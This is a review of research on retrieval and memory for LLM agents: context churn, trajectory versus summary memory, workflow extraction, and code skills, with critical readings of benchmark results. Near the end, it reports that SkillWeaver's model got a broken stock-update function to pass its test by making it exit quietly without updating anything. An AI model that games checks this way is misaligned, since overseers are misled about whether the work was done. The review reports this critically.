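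### Context churn

Ferraz and colleagues suggest a mechanism, which they call context churn. The agent's past actions stay in the prompt for the whole task, but dynamic retrieval keeps removing the demonstrations that led to them. Suppose a retrieved trajectory shows an agent heating an egg, and the model follows it by carrying a potato to the microwave. At the next step, the search instead returns trajectories about placing objects on counters. The prompt still includes the trip to the microwave, but not the demonstration that led to it. The model has to choose its next action from weaker evidence, and one bad search can derail a task that was going well.

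Ferraz and colleagues offer churn as a possible cause, but none of their experiments isolates it, and it fits only part of the data. More demonstrations mean that more text changes at each step, which would account for dynamic retrieval losing its lead on ALFWorld as K rises from one to four. But the same reasoning predicts a growing loss on ScienceWorld, where dynamic retrieval improved relative to static retrieval.

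Any such effect is probably weaker in RAP, because its examples usually stay in place while the agent carries out an action plan, and old actions drop out of the prompt along with the examples that led to them.

Searching at every step also takes more computation. Software that runs these models normally keeps a KV cache, which stores the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so each new step requires work only on the new text. The demonstrations sit at the start of the prompt, so when they change, the model has to reprocess everything after them, including the agent's whole history.

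### Is the key or the timing responsible?

The two conditions differ in what the search compares and how often it runs, so the results don't show which difference matters. Repeating the static search at every step wouldn't separate them, because the instruction never changes and the search would return the same trajectories each time. Ferraz and colleagues didn't test two other variants. One would search once with the first observation added to the query, which would change what the search compares but not how often it runs. The other would keep the first set of demonstrations and add new ones beside it, which would allow fresh searches without removing anything from the prompt.

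When their store held only trajectories of the three hard types, Ministral's success rate on hard ALFWorld tasks with four demonstrations was 62.8% with static retrieval and 65.6% with dynamic retrieval. The static result is close to the 65.0% with the full store, which suggests that matching on descriptions was already finding tasks of the right type. The dynamic result is ten points better than with the full store, probably because the narrower store has fewer tasks of the wrong type to retrieve. Most ALFWorld games open alike, with the agent walking from one piece of furniture to another, so a search on partial trajectories can bring back the wrong type of task.

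However, this doesn't explain the results for the two larger Qwen models. Even with the store restricted to hard tasks, dynamic retrieval lowered Qwen 2.5-7B's performance on those tasks by 13 points and the 1M version's by 10. Some other part of the method must be hurting these models, possibly churn.

The dynamic condition also tests only one kind of trajectory matching. It compresses a whole stored trajectory into one vector and compares it with a query that may contain only two or three steps. A poor result for this method may be weak evidence about step-level search like RAP's.

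The format of the keys is untested too. Ferraz and colleagues always embedded trajectories as JSON for the search, with a single embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, because the trajectories it found looked satisfactory to them. They did vary the format in which the agent sees the retrieved trajectories. With static retrieval and four demonstrations, Qwen 2.5-7B completed 83.6% of ALFWorld games when the demonstrations were in a JSON chat format and 1.5% when they were in plain text. For Ministral the figures were 64.2% and 48.5%. Both gaps are larger than any difference between static and dynamic retrieval for the same model in the tables above.

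### Can the search recognise the same procedure with different objects?

An agent's success rate depends on both the quality of the search and the model's ability to use what the search finds. Most studies of agent memory measure only the final result, as *Memp* (2025) does when it compares ways of storing, retrieving and updating procedures on ALFWorld and a travel-planning benchmark. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (Krishnan, 2025) scores the search alone. It tests whether a search for "heat an apple and place it in the fridge" finds stored trajectories that follow the same procedure, even if they involve a plate or a mug.

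In the first experiment, the store held 78 ALFWorld trajectories from a scripted expert, and each search returned five. GPT-5 rated from 1 to 10 how well each trajectory matched the task's procedure, and a rating of 6 or more counted as relevant. Krishnan chose this cut-off because any higher one left some tasks with no relevant trajectories.

The main measure is mean average precision (MAP), which is higher when relevant items appear near the top of the results. Suppose only the first and third of five results are relevant. The share of relevant results so far is 1/1 at the first position and 2/3 at the third, so the average precision is (1 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.83. MAP is the mean of this number over all queries. Because Krishnan computed it within the retrieved results, it reflects their order more than what the search missed.

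Every query was a task, and the experiment varied what the stored keys contained. Eighteen queries used objects that appeared in the store, and eighteen used objects that didn't.

| Stored key | MAP, familiar objects | MAP, unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the procedure, without object names | 0.754 | 0.671 |
| Task wording, objects, actions and summary | 0.844 | 0.592 |
| Task wording, objects and actions | 0.794 | 0.565 |
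| Actions only | 0.756 | 0.488 |
| BM25 (standard word-matching search) | 0.815 | 0.469 |
| Share of words in common | 0.780 | 0.456 |

Among the first four rows, which use embeddings, keys made of actions alone did worst on unfamiliar objects. Adding the task's wording and objects improved the results in both columns. This is evidence against replacing the task description with actions. But as in RAP's ablations, no key used the stored task description alone, so the experiment can't show whether actions add anything to it.

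The summaries ranked last with familiar objects but first with unfamiliar ones. GPT-5 wrote them by describing each trajectory in general terms, such as finding an item, heating it and storing it somewhere cold. Because the summary of a trajectory involving a plate doesn't mention the plate, it can match a query about an apple. Here the summary serves only as a retrieval key, so an agent could still receive the full trajectory.

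That ranking is uncertain for several reasons. With 18 queries in each column, one query can change MAP by up to 0.056, so the summaries' lead of 0.079 over the runner-up could come from two queries. The tasks with unfamiliar objects also had fewer relevant trajectories in the store, as Krishnan acknowledges, which would lower every score in that column. When Krishnan had people label 200 of the retrieved trajectories, their agreement with GPT-5, the judge, was only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.178). People called 48 of the 200 relevant, and the published figures imply that GPT-5 accepted only about a quarter of those. GPT-5 also wrote the summaries, so its judgments of which procedures are similar could favour them, although Krishnan argues that a strict judge treats all the methods alike.

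A second experiment fixed the imbalance, using 336 trajectories generated by GPT-4 and 40 tasks, each with at least eight relevant trajectories in the store. Because the ratings were expensive, Krishnan compared only two keys and left out the summaries. Keys with the task description, observations and actions scored 0.795, and those with actions alone scored 0.723. The fuller keys did better on single-object tasks (0.842 against 0.668) and on tasks that combine several objects (0.791 against 0.699), but worse on tasks such as heating or cleaning something (0.746 against 0.802). The fuller keys add both the task description and the observations, so the gain could come from either.

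The size of the store seemed to matter more than the contents of the key. With random subsets of 78 trajectories, the fuller keys scored 0.644 on average, 0.15 lower than with the full store. Krishnan measured this with a different set of 20 queries, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

### Why an embedding may lose the order of steps

Krishnan blames the weak results on how the embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, builds a vector for a text. It computes one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages them:

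embed(S) = (1/n) · (e(w₁) + e(w₂) + … + e(wₙ))

If each e(w) depended only on the token itself, token order would not affect the sum. "Take apple, heat apple, put apple in fridge" would have the same vector as "put apple in fridge, heat apple, take apple", although only the first is a workable procedure. But each token's vector also depends on its neighbours and position, so some information about order survives. Krishnan argues that averaging weakens this information too much for it to be useful. That is plausible, but the benchmark did not test whether shuffling a trajectory's steps changes the search results.

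If the argument is right, it mainly affects methods that embed whole trajectories in this way. The embedding would amount to a list of the things the trajectory mentions, so two different chores in the same kitchen would look alike. RAP avoids the problem because it embeds each step separately, and a single step such as "clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1" has little information about order to lose. Ferraz and colleagues embed whole trajectories, but with a different embedding model, so the weakness may not fully apply to their method.

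### Letting a language model choose

Retrieval can also improve with a better way of judging relevance, without a better key. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) compared an embedding search on task descriptions with a language model that picks from the stored items. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini in Gaia2, a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. The stored items were heuristics, short written lessons from earlier attempts, so the results may not apply to stores of trajectories. The lessons came from 244 practice tasks, and the 76 test tasks used the same apps with different contacts, files and calendars.

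The embedding search ranked lessons by the cosine similarity between the new task and the task each lesson came from. In the alternative, GPT-5.2 received the new task and the stored lessons, including their text and whether the original attempt had succeeded. It broke the task into likely steps, then scored lessons from 0 to 100 for how much they would help. The table shows the agent's success rate in percent, averaged over information-seeking tasks and tasks that involve carrying out actions. Without lessons, the rate was 48.3%.

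| Lessons retrieved | Embedding search on task descriptions | Ranking by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| 5 | 49.5 | 53.8 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 53.1 |
| 20 | 53.3 | 56.1 |

GPT-5.2's choices were better at every size except one. Allard and colleagues explain that the embedding search found tasks that used the same tools, such as other calendar tasks for a calendar task, but didn't favour lessons about the mistakes the agent was likely to make. One lesson, for instance, told the agent to look up email addresses before writing to people named in a calendar event. That lesson is useful for any task that involves emailing people by name, whatever else the instruction says.

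The advantage is modest. At 20 lessons, it amounts to five more successes in 228 attempts. Four of these were on the information-seeking tasks, which count for half of the average but make up only 28 of the 76 test tasks. The embedding results varied by more than this as the number of lessons changed, from 46.7% with two lessons to 53.0% with four, without a clear trend. Random selection did about as well as the embedding search, reaching 53.8% at best, though it needed more lessons in the prompt. Some of GPT-5.2's advantage may come from its being a stronger model than the agent, since breaking down a task to choose lessons for it is already a form of planning.

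The same test included AutoGuide, a 2024 system that searches as the situation changes. It has a model describe the agent's current context after each observation and picks up to three written guidelines to suit it. Allard and colleagues' version completed 61.9% of the information-seeking tasks, against 53.6% for the agent without memory, but only 39.6% of the action tasks, against 43.1%. AutoGuide writes its guidelines differently from the other systems, so this isn't a clean test of timing, but it is another case in which searching at each step helped on one kind of task and not on another.

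Having a model rank every stored item becomes impractical as the store grows. Allard and colleagues had a few hundred short lessons, whereas Ferraz and colleagues had more than 3,500 full trajectories for each game, far too many to fit in one prompt. For larger stores, Allard and colleagues suggest using an embedding search to make a shortlist and a language model to choose from it, but they haven't tested this.

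## Should the agent see a whole trajectory or a written summary of it?

Which works better depends on the task. In ALFWorld, agents have done better with whole trajectories in the prompt than with written summaries of them. On websites, the difference has been small. On a simulated phone, where attempts are long and the data change from task to task, short written lessons have done clearly better. Two studies also put summaries and trajectories in the same prompt, and this combination did best on ALFWorld in both studies.

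### How AWM writes a workflow

Most of the details in a trajectory will never come up again. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, take the example of an instruction to buy dry cat food on Amazon and have it delivered. Few users will repeat that exact request, but nearly every purchase on Amazon involves searching for a product. AWM keeps the search and drops the cat food, in four steps:

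1. A language model reads one or more trajectories together with their instructions. Its prompt tells it to look for sequences of actions that recur across tasks, to keep only those with at least two steps, and to avoid near-duplicates.
2. The model writes each sequence out as a workflow and replaces specific values with placeholders, so that "dry cat food" becomes {product-name}.
3. It adds a short description of the workflow's purpose. Steps can also include a sentence about the state of the page and the reasoning behind the action.
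4. The software adds the workflows to the agent's prompt.

One workflow from Mind2Web covers searching on Amazon and sorting the results. It has four actions: type {search-term} in the search box, click "Go", open the sort menu and click {sort-option}.

AWM can run offline or online. Offline, the model gets all the annotated training examples for a website in one prompt and writes a single set of workflows, which the agent has for every test task. Online, the agent starts with no training examples or workflows. After each test task, another language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and if it accepts the attempt, AWM extracts workflows from it for later tasks. The judge has no answer key, so workflows from failed attempts sometimes enter memory.

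In its online version, AWM can build one workflow from another. On WebArena's map site, early tasks produced the workflow "find a place by its name". When a later task required a place's zip code, the agent followed this workflow and then took the extra steps to get the code. AWM stored the longer sequence as "get the zip code of a place". The success rate on this site rose quickly over the first 40 or so tasks and then levelled off.

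AWM gives the agent every workflow it has stored for the current website instead of searching by similarity, which is practical because there are only about seven per site. Synapse retrieves the whole trajectories nearest to the new task. Comparing the two systems therefore varies both how the software selects past experience and the form in which the agent sees it.

### Where AWM's gains came from

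Wang and colleagues ran AWM online with GPT-4 on WebArena and compared it with BrowserGym, an agent without memory. The published version of BrowserGym reads each page as both HTML and an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's elements. AWM reads only the accessibility tree, so Wang and colleagues also ran BrowserGym with only the tree.

| WebArena success rate (%), GPT-4 | All 812 tasks | One task per template (197) |
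|---|---|---|
| AWM | 35.5 | 33.2 |
| SteP, with 14 workflows written by human experts | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| BrowserGym, published version | 23.5 | – |
| BrowserGym, same page format as AWM | 15.0 | 20.5 |

AWM also took fewer steps per task than BrowserGym with the same page format (5.9 against 7.9).

WebArena's designers generated many of its tasks from shared templates, so a workflow from one task can nearly solve others from the same template. The right-hand column shows results with only one task per template. AWM still led the baseline, but by 12.7 points instead of 20.5. The workflows carry over to new kinds of task, but repeated templates probably account for part of the 20.5-point gap.

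The comparison with Synapse on Mind2Web is fairly well controlled, because Wang and colleagues kept Synapse's way of shortening pages but replaced its retrieved trajectories with workflows. With GPT-3.5, AWM got 34.6% of steps right and Synapse got 30.6%. Most of the gain came from picking the right element on the page (39.0% against 34.0%). Wang and colleagues suggest that a concrete example biases the agent toward elements like those in the example, and that placeholders reduce this bias.

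Workflows can introduce their own bias. With GPT-4, AWM picked the right element more often than MindAct (50.6% against 41.6%) but scored lower on whether the action was right (57.3 against 60.6). The agent may have followed a workflow on pages where it needed to do something else.

One of Wang and colleagues' own ablations weakens the case for summarising. They replaced the language model with a simple program that groups trajectories by their sequence of action types (click, click, type), keeps one from each group, and deletes steps that could not have run. On WebArena it also keeps only one trajectory per template. The agent then sees whole trajectories with their original values, not divided into routines. On WebArena this version completed 35.6% of tasks, against 35.5% for the version with a language model. On Mind2Web it got 43.4% of steps right, against 45.1% for the language model's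 workflows and 36.2% for MindAct. Whole trajectories therefore achieved all of AWM's gain on WebArena and about four-fifths of it on Mind2Web. Both versions give the agent a small, varied set of examples, usually from the right website, and that may matter more than the rewriting.

Even having workflows from the right kind of website may matter less than it seems. In Mind2Web's test on unfamiliar domains, AWM's offline version had none, so Wang and colleagues gave the agent randomly chosen workflows from the training domains. With GPT-4, it still got 32.6% of steps right, against 18.6% for MindAct. A workflow for booking flights is unlikely to help much on a discussion forum, so part of AWM's lead probably comes from other differences in the prompt.

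The wording of the workflows made little difference. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the workflows' actions from code into sentences, the share of correct steps rose from 45.1% to 45.4%, while the share of fully correct tasks fell from 4.8% to 3.6%. Describing each page in a sentence worked slightly better than including its shortened HTML (34.6% against 33.8%), and including both was worst (32.9%). The shortened HTML often lacked the correct element, so it could contradict the description. Letting the agent call workflows as single actions also had little effect on the scores.

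### The same comparison on newer models

AWM's results date from 2024, and agents without memory now do much better on WebArena than BrowserGym did. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reran Synapse and AWM on three 2025 models as baselines for its own system.

ReasoningBank stores short written notes instead of trajectories or routines. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes several notes about it, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of advice. The notes leave out low-level details such as which button to click. For a new task, an embedding search finds the most similar past tasks, and the software adds their notes to the agent's instructions. The memory starts empty. Ouyang and colleagues left WebArena's map site out of their tests because it had technical problems.

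| WebArena success rate (%) | No memory | Synapse | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

AWM led Synapse by two points with one model, tied with it on another and trailed by about two points on the third. Neither system beat an agent without memory by more than four points. On Mind2Web, AWM's four-point lead over Synapse also disappeared with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where they got 41.0% and 41.2% of steps right. A plausible reason is that newer models can already search a shop or sort a list, so a routine for doing so adds little.

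ReasoningBank's notes helped more, by 4.6 to 8.3 points. They also reduced the number of steps, mostly on tasks the agent completed. Ouyang and colleagues stress an average lead of 4.6 points over the best baseline on tasks that span several websites, but WebArena has only 29 such tasks, so the lead is little more than one task.

A later test in *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) didn't reproduce ReasoningBank's advantage. It compared memory systems on three WebArena sites, using a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. The agent completed 44.6% of tasks without memory, 49.8% with ReasoningBank, 50.8% with both ExpeL and *Memp*, and 52.0% with AWM. These systems all store some kind of summary, and they finished within about two points of each other. Ouyang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues each found that their own system did best, so their rankings of the other systems are more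 neutral evidence. Together, the two studies give no firm order among written workflows, strategy notes and whole trajectories on websites.

### Household games favour whole trajectories

ExpeL, the agent that practises on training tasks before a single attempt at each new one, uses both trajectories and written insights. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 build a list of insights from the practice attempts. GPT-4 compares a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or reads several successes from different tasks, and can then add an insight, rewrite one, or vote one up or down. Each insight starts with a score of two and is removed when its score reaches zero. At test time, a GPT-3.5 agent receives the entire list along with the retrieved trajectories.

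Zhao and colleagues also ran the agent with only one kind of memory. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia, it got 36% right with insights alone and 31% with trajectories alone. On ALFWorld, trajectories did better, at 55% against 50% for insights. On WebShop the two were about equal, at 37% for insights and 38% for trajectories. With both, the agent reached 39% on HotpotQA and 59% on ALFWorld, compared with 28% and 40% for ReAct.

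Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. HotpotQA calls for general habits of analysis, such as considering whether an earlier search already found the answer. ALFWorld accepts only a specific set of actions, and a trajectory shows them in use. ALFWorld trajectories are also short, so a summary saves little space. Those that HiPlan divided into milestones averaged roughly ten actions.

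The trajectories helped only when they were well chosen. ExpeL reached a 59% success rate on ALFWorld by matching task descriptions, compared with 42.5% using random successful trajectories. When Zhao and colleagues searched with the agent's latest reasoning step instead, the rate was 48.5%. They suspected that changing the examples partway through a task made the agent unstable, an effect Ferraz and colleagues later called context churn.

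*Memp* makes a larger comparison of the two forms. Its "scripts" are abstract summaries of expert trajectories, written by a language model. The table gives success rates in percent on ALFWorld's test tasks.

| Model | No memory | Scripts | Trajectories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.1 | 56.4 | 74.3 | 77.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0 | 53.6 | 71.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.3 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 77.2 |

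Trajectories beat scripts by 8 to 18 points, and combining the two added another 3 to 8. *DuoMem* (2026) also treats the combination as the richest form of memory.

In *DuoMem*, the agent sees one full trajectory as an example dialogue and then several scripts alongside the first observation of its own task.

In *Memp*, success with scripts was lower on ALFWorld's test tasks than on its development tasks for all three models (56.4% against 66.7% for GPT-4o), and success with trajectories was higher (74.3% against 67.2%). These results suggest the opposite of the paper's conclusion that scripts generalise better to new tasks, while trajectories suit tasks close to past ones.

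The same experiment included TravelPlanner, in which an agent plans a trip of several days. Trajectories beat scripts on common sense with every model. On hard constraints, such as the budget, GPT-4o and Claude did best without memory. GPT-4o scored 12.9 without memory, 5.5 with scripts, 8.3 with trajectories and 9.8 with both. A past trip has its own budget and dates, so its record may distract the model from those of the new trip.

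### Long tasks with changing data favour written lessons

Allard and colleagues found the opposite on Gaia2, the simulated phone. Each of their heuristics combines an analysis of why an attempt succeeded or failed with a guideline that pairs a trigger with an action. In one practice task, the agent had to reschedule an event but created a new one without deleting the original. The resulting guideline was to create the replacement first and then delete the original. In a later task, the agent had to replace several wine tastings with new events. This wasn't strictly rescheduling, but the agent cited the "safe reschedule" procedure in its reasoning and deleted each original.

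The agent succeeded 46.4% of the time with raw trajectories in its prompt, 56.1% with 20 heuristics, and 48.3% without memory. Heuristics led to 22 more successes than trajectories in 228 attempts. Many details in an old trajectory are useless because the data differ between practice and test tasks.

Heuristics are also much shorter than trajectories, which alone might explain their advantage. To check, Allard and colleagues varied the amount of past experience in the prompt and plotted success against its length in tokens. Heuristics stayed ahead throughout, leading by 5.5 points on action tasks with about 20 experiences and by 23.8 points on information-seeking tasks with 40. But both figures compare equal numbers of experiences, so the trajectories took up far more of the prompt. At 40 experiences, they were approaching the length at which the model's performance starts to drop. The 23.8-point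 gap therefore combines the effect of the heuristics' content with the harm from a very long prompt.

The heuristics mainly made the agent more consistent. The share of tasks it completed in all three runs rose by 8.3 points on action tasks and 10.6 points on information-seeking tasks, while the share it completed at least once rose less. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, the overall gain was only 1.3 points, and results on the telecom tasks got slightly worse. Those tasks combine small problems in many ways, and the agent has to guide a user who also takes actions, so a past lesson is less likely to fit.

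### Lessons from failed attempts

Summaries make it easier to use failures. An agent that imitates a failed trajectory may repeat the mistake, whereas a language model that reads the trajectory can write down what to avoid. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on WebArena's shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash by adding failed attempts to memories that had held only successes. ReasoningBank improved from 46.5% to 49.7%, Synapse barely changed (40.6% to 41.7%), and AWM got worse (44.4% to 42.2%). The changes are small, at most six tasks out of 187, but they fit the designs. AWM extracts routines worth repeating, and failed attempts are a poor source of those.

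On Gaia2, heuristics from failures alone did better overall (58.9%) than heuristics from successes alone (49.9%). The whole advantage came from information-seeking tasks, where the rates were 67.9% and 47.6%. On action tasks, heuristics from successes did slightly better (52.1% against 50.0%). Allard and colleagues suggest that failures help an agent rule out bad ways of searching, while successes reinforce sequences of actions that work. The size of the difference is uncertain because the test had so few information-seeking tasks.

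Learning from failures requires knowing which attempts failed. When the Gaia2 agent had to judge its own attempts, it was right 70% of the time, and its success rate with the resulting heuristics fell from 56.1% to 51.2%. ReasoningBank's judge was about as accurate (72.7%), but Ouyang and colleagues found that raising the judge's simulated accuracy to as high as 90% made little difference.

*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) divides the lessons into three types. Strategy tips come from clean successes. Recovery tips come from attempts in which the agent corrected an error, for example by adding a payment method after a checkout failed. Optimisation tips come from successes that took too many steps, such as emptying a shopping cart one item at a time when a single command would do.

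They tested the tips with GPT-4.1 on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps through their programming interfaces. The success rate on new tasks rose from 69.6% to 73.2%. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, typically with three variants each, and the share of scenarios in which the agent completed every variant rose from 50.0% to 64.3%, or eight more scenarios out of 56. Six of those eight were in the hardest group. The experiment had no condition without recovery tips and none with raw trajectories, so the results don't establish how much the failures contributed or whether summaries worked better than trajectories.

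Fang and colleagues compared tips that summarised whole tasks with tips that summarised subtasks, such as logging in or fetching a long list. With the same embedding search, the agent had a slightly higher success rate on single tasks with subtask tips (73.8% against 72.0%), but completed more scenarios with whole-task tips (62.5% against 57.1%). The researchers suggest that variants of the same scenario may retrieve different subtask tips, which makes the agent's behaviour less uniform.

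### How much a store can shrink

MACLA, the system in *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents through Bayesian Selection* (Forouzandeh, Peng and colleagues, 2025), compressed 2,851 ALFWorld training trajectories into 187 procedures, or about 15 trajectories per procedure. A frozen language model cuts each trajectory into subtasks and writes a procedure for each one, with a goal, the conditions that must hold beforehand, a general sequence of actions and the expected result. MACLA merges a new procedure with an existing one if their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.85.

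Merging makes it possible to keep a track record, because many attempts now use the same entry. MACLA counts a procedure's successes α and failures β and estimates its reliability as α / (α + β). It then ranks the candidates by an expected utility:

EU = Rel · α/(α+β) · R − Risk · β/(α+β) · C + λ · H

Rel is the similarity to the present situation, R the reward for success, and Risk the share of past failures in similar situations. C is the cost of a failure, and H is a measure of uncertainty that favours procedures with few trials. Suppose one procedure has a similarity of 0.90 and succeeded in eight of ten trials, and another has a similarity of 0.95 and succeeded in four of ten. With R = 1, the first term is 0.72 for the first procedure and 0.38 for the second, so MACLA would probably choose the first, which is less similar but more reliable, while top-K search would choose the second.

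With Llama 2 7B, a small 2023 model, MACLA completed 90.3% of unseen ALFWorld tasks, and 81.2% without its reliability ranking. Limiting the store to 25 procedures cut the rate to 64.1%, while raising the limit from 200 to 300 made no real difference, so the tasks evidently need fewer than 200. The experiment didn't test raw trajectories, so it shows that a small store is enough for this game but not that it beats a large one.

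Compression worked less well for SQL, the standard language for querying databases. MACLA reused 78% of its procedures on ALFWorld and 51% on an SQL benchmark. A procedure for heating any object works on an egg or a potato, but a query about customers' ages doesn't transfer to a table of employees' years of experience, because the column names differ.

Even a small store can make an agent more expensive to run. In Allard and colleagues' tests on Gaia2, 20 heuristics added about 20,000 tokens to a system prompt of about 12,000, and the agent reread them at every step. Its input tokens rose by 85% compared with no memory. Because the provider charges less for text it has already processed, the cost of running the agent rose by only 15%, or 40% including the cost of writing and choosing the heuristics. Whole trajectories would have cost more. Among the systems that Ye and colleagues tested on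 WebArena, AWM had the smallest store, at 890 tokens, and its success rate was 2.2 points higher than that of ReasoningBank, which stored 24,362 tokens.

### What a summary leaves out

A summary can discard details the agent needs, as happened with Auto-Dreamer, a system by Ye and colleagues that trains a model to rewrite groups of stored notes into fewer, more general ones. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp, with the clock on desk 2 and the lamp on desk 1. The untrained model's notes kept more of the specific locations. The trained model replaced them with general advice about light sources and examining objects, and the agent kept examining the wrong desk until it failed. The trained model led by 4.9 points across the other five types of ALFWorld task, but by only one point when the lamp tasks were included.

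Specific notes also cause failures. In a ScienceWorld task, the agent had to put a living thing in the red box in the kitchen. It failed when its notes from earlier tasks mentioned a blue box in the living room and a green box in the bathroom, but succeeded with a general note about moving the object to the box specified in the task. A lamp's location is worth recording if the next task takes place in the same room, but a box's colour can mislead the agent if the next task specifies a different box. The model writes the summary before it receives the next task, so it can't reliably select the details that will help.

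Summarizing can also introduce mistakes that were not in the trajectory. In another ScienceWorld example, a past attempt had focused on an adult elephant, but the model's note about it mentioned both an adult and a baby. The agent tried to follow the note, named an object that didn't exist, and retried 16 times until it ran out of steps.

The quality of a summary depends on its writer. On HotpotQA, ExpeL's agent answered 39% of questions correctly with insights written by GPT-4, and 32% with insights written by either GPT-3.5 or people. Also giving GPT-4 the agent's reflections on its failures lowered accuracy to 29%, barely above ReAct's 28%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of the reflections were false and misled GPT-4.

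## Do subroutines the agent can call do better than ones it reads?

An agent that reads a workflow must still carry it out step by step, and can make a mistake at any step. If the workflow is stored as code, the agent can run it with a single action. On websites, this has reduced steps and raised success rates. The one experiment that separates the possible causes suggests that most of the improvement in success rates comes from testing routines before storing them, and little from being able to call them. Functions written for one website are seldom useful on another.

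### How SkillWeaver writes its functions

Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWeaver*, had an agent practise on each website before it received any user's task there. Synapse and AWM learn from annotated examples or earlier tasks, whereas SkillWeaver's trajectories come from its own exploration. The agent, running on GPT-4o, spent 160 iterations on each site. In each one it either attempted a new skill or tested an existing one. The process has five steps:

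1. A language model looks at the current page and the functions written so far, and proposes something new to learn. It rates each idea for usefulness, adds the number of clicks and typing actions the task would take, and picks the idea with the highest total.
2. The agent attempts the proposed task with ordinary browser actions and any functions it already has.
3. A language model reads the record of the attempt, including screenshots, and judges whether it succeeded.
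4. If it did, the model turns the trajectory into a Python function that controls the browser, with parameters in place of specific values. A program checks the code for common mistakes and asks for a new version if it finds any.
5. The software runs the function as a test. If the function needs arguments, the model makes some up. When the code fails, the model edits it in light of the error.

On Drugs.com, a medicine information site, the agent wrote a function called `identify_pill` that takes a pill's imprint and, optionally, its colour and shape. The function opens the site's pill identifier, accepts the terms, fills in the form and clicks the search button. An earlier version failed because several buttons on the page matched the name "Search", so the model rewrote that line to select a specific one. The function's docstring, a description at the top of the code, records this repair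 and a successful search for a white oval pill with the imprint "93 5510".

Later functions can call earlier ones. On a car-sales site, the agent wrote a function that applies several search filters at once by calling one function that closes pop-up overlays and two others that narrow the search.

### How the agent gets the right functions

When a task arrives, SkillWeaver has a language model read the list of functions, break the task into steps, and decide whether each function would be useful. It also removes functions whose preconditions don't hold on the current site, such as a checkout function when the shopping cart is empty. It doesn't use embedding search to select functions.

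The agent sees the name, parameters and docstring of each selected function, but not its code. One test task is to identify the pill with the imprint M366. The agent can do this by calling `identify_pill` with "M366", whereas without the function it would have to find the page, accept the terms, fill in the form and submit it.

### What the functions added

Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues tested the agent on WebArena and on four live websites. The figures are success rates in percent.

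| Test | Model | Without functions | With functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 22.6 | 29.8 |
| WebArena | GPT-4o-mini | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Live websites, 57 tasks | GPT-4o | 40.2 | 56.2 |

GPT-4o wrote the functions in every case, including those that the smaller GPT-4o-mini used.

The published relative gains for WebArena are inconsistent. The success rates imply gains of 32% for GPT-4o and 53% for GPT-4o-mini, but the results table lists 32% and 45%, and the text gives 39.8% and 54.3%. The 39.8% figure matches the gain on the live websites, so it probably belongs there.

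On the live websites, the agent completed nine more of the 57 tasks with functions than without, calculated from the rates for each site. Five of those were on Drugs.com, where it went from 15 to 20 out of 23. On the car-sales site, it completed one of the nine tasks there with or without functions. The functions brought it to the right final page in four of the nine, but it then failed at steps that required it to interpret the page.

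Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues also compared the agent's functions with the human-written official programming interfaces of the WebArena sites. The agent's functions did about as well on the forum and the shop, where the official interfaces are limited, and worse on the code-hosting and map sites, where they are extensive.

None of these tests shows that the benefit comes from calling the functions. The docstrings also describe where things are on the site and what went wrong in earlier attempts, and no condition gave the agent this information as text alone. AWM scored higher on WebArena, but with a different model and a different agent, so that comparison doesn't answer the question either.

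### Missing functions and wrong arguments

An agent with a good library can still fail to use it. For the task "Save a hamburger recipe" on a cooking site, SkillWeaver had already written a function that searches recipes by type of cuisine. The agent could have called it with "hamburger", but didn't.

In another task, the agent had to find recipes for gluten-free chocolate chip cookies without nuts. It chose a suitable function but passed it "chocolate chip, -nuts". The site's search didn't support the minus sign and returned nothing. The right wording was "chocolate chip without nuts". Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues saw such mistakes even when people had written the functions, so better code would not remove them.

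SkillWeaver's testing can also pass broken functions, because it counts a function as verified if it runs without raising an error. One function was supposed to update a product's stock level, but it couldn't find the buttons it needed. The model tried to fix it by adding a check before each click, so that the function printed a message and stopped when a button was missing. It then passed the test without updating anything. A function for adding collaborators to a software project had the opposite problem, because testing it required a real user's email address and the agent had none.

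### Why a fixed sequence can fail

Wang and colleagues had tried callable routines a year earlier, as a variant of AWM. The agent kept the written workflows in its prompt and could also run each one as a function. On Mind2Web with GPT-4, it got more steps right than the text-only version (46.4% compared with 45.1%) but completed fewer tasks (3.6% compared with 4.8%). The paper's discussion gives both versions the same task success, 3.2%, which contradicts its table. The agent called a workflow in only 18.5% of tasks, so the experiment is weak evidence of how agents would do if they used their functions freely.

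The same work illustrates the danger with a function for booking flights, which types the departure city, destination and dates, then submits the form. Many sites respond to "New York" with a list of nearby airports and wait for a choice. The function runs to the end without returning control to the model, so the model can't pick an airport. An agent that follows the same workflow as text sees the list at the next step and can choose from it.

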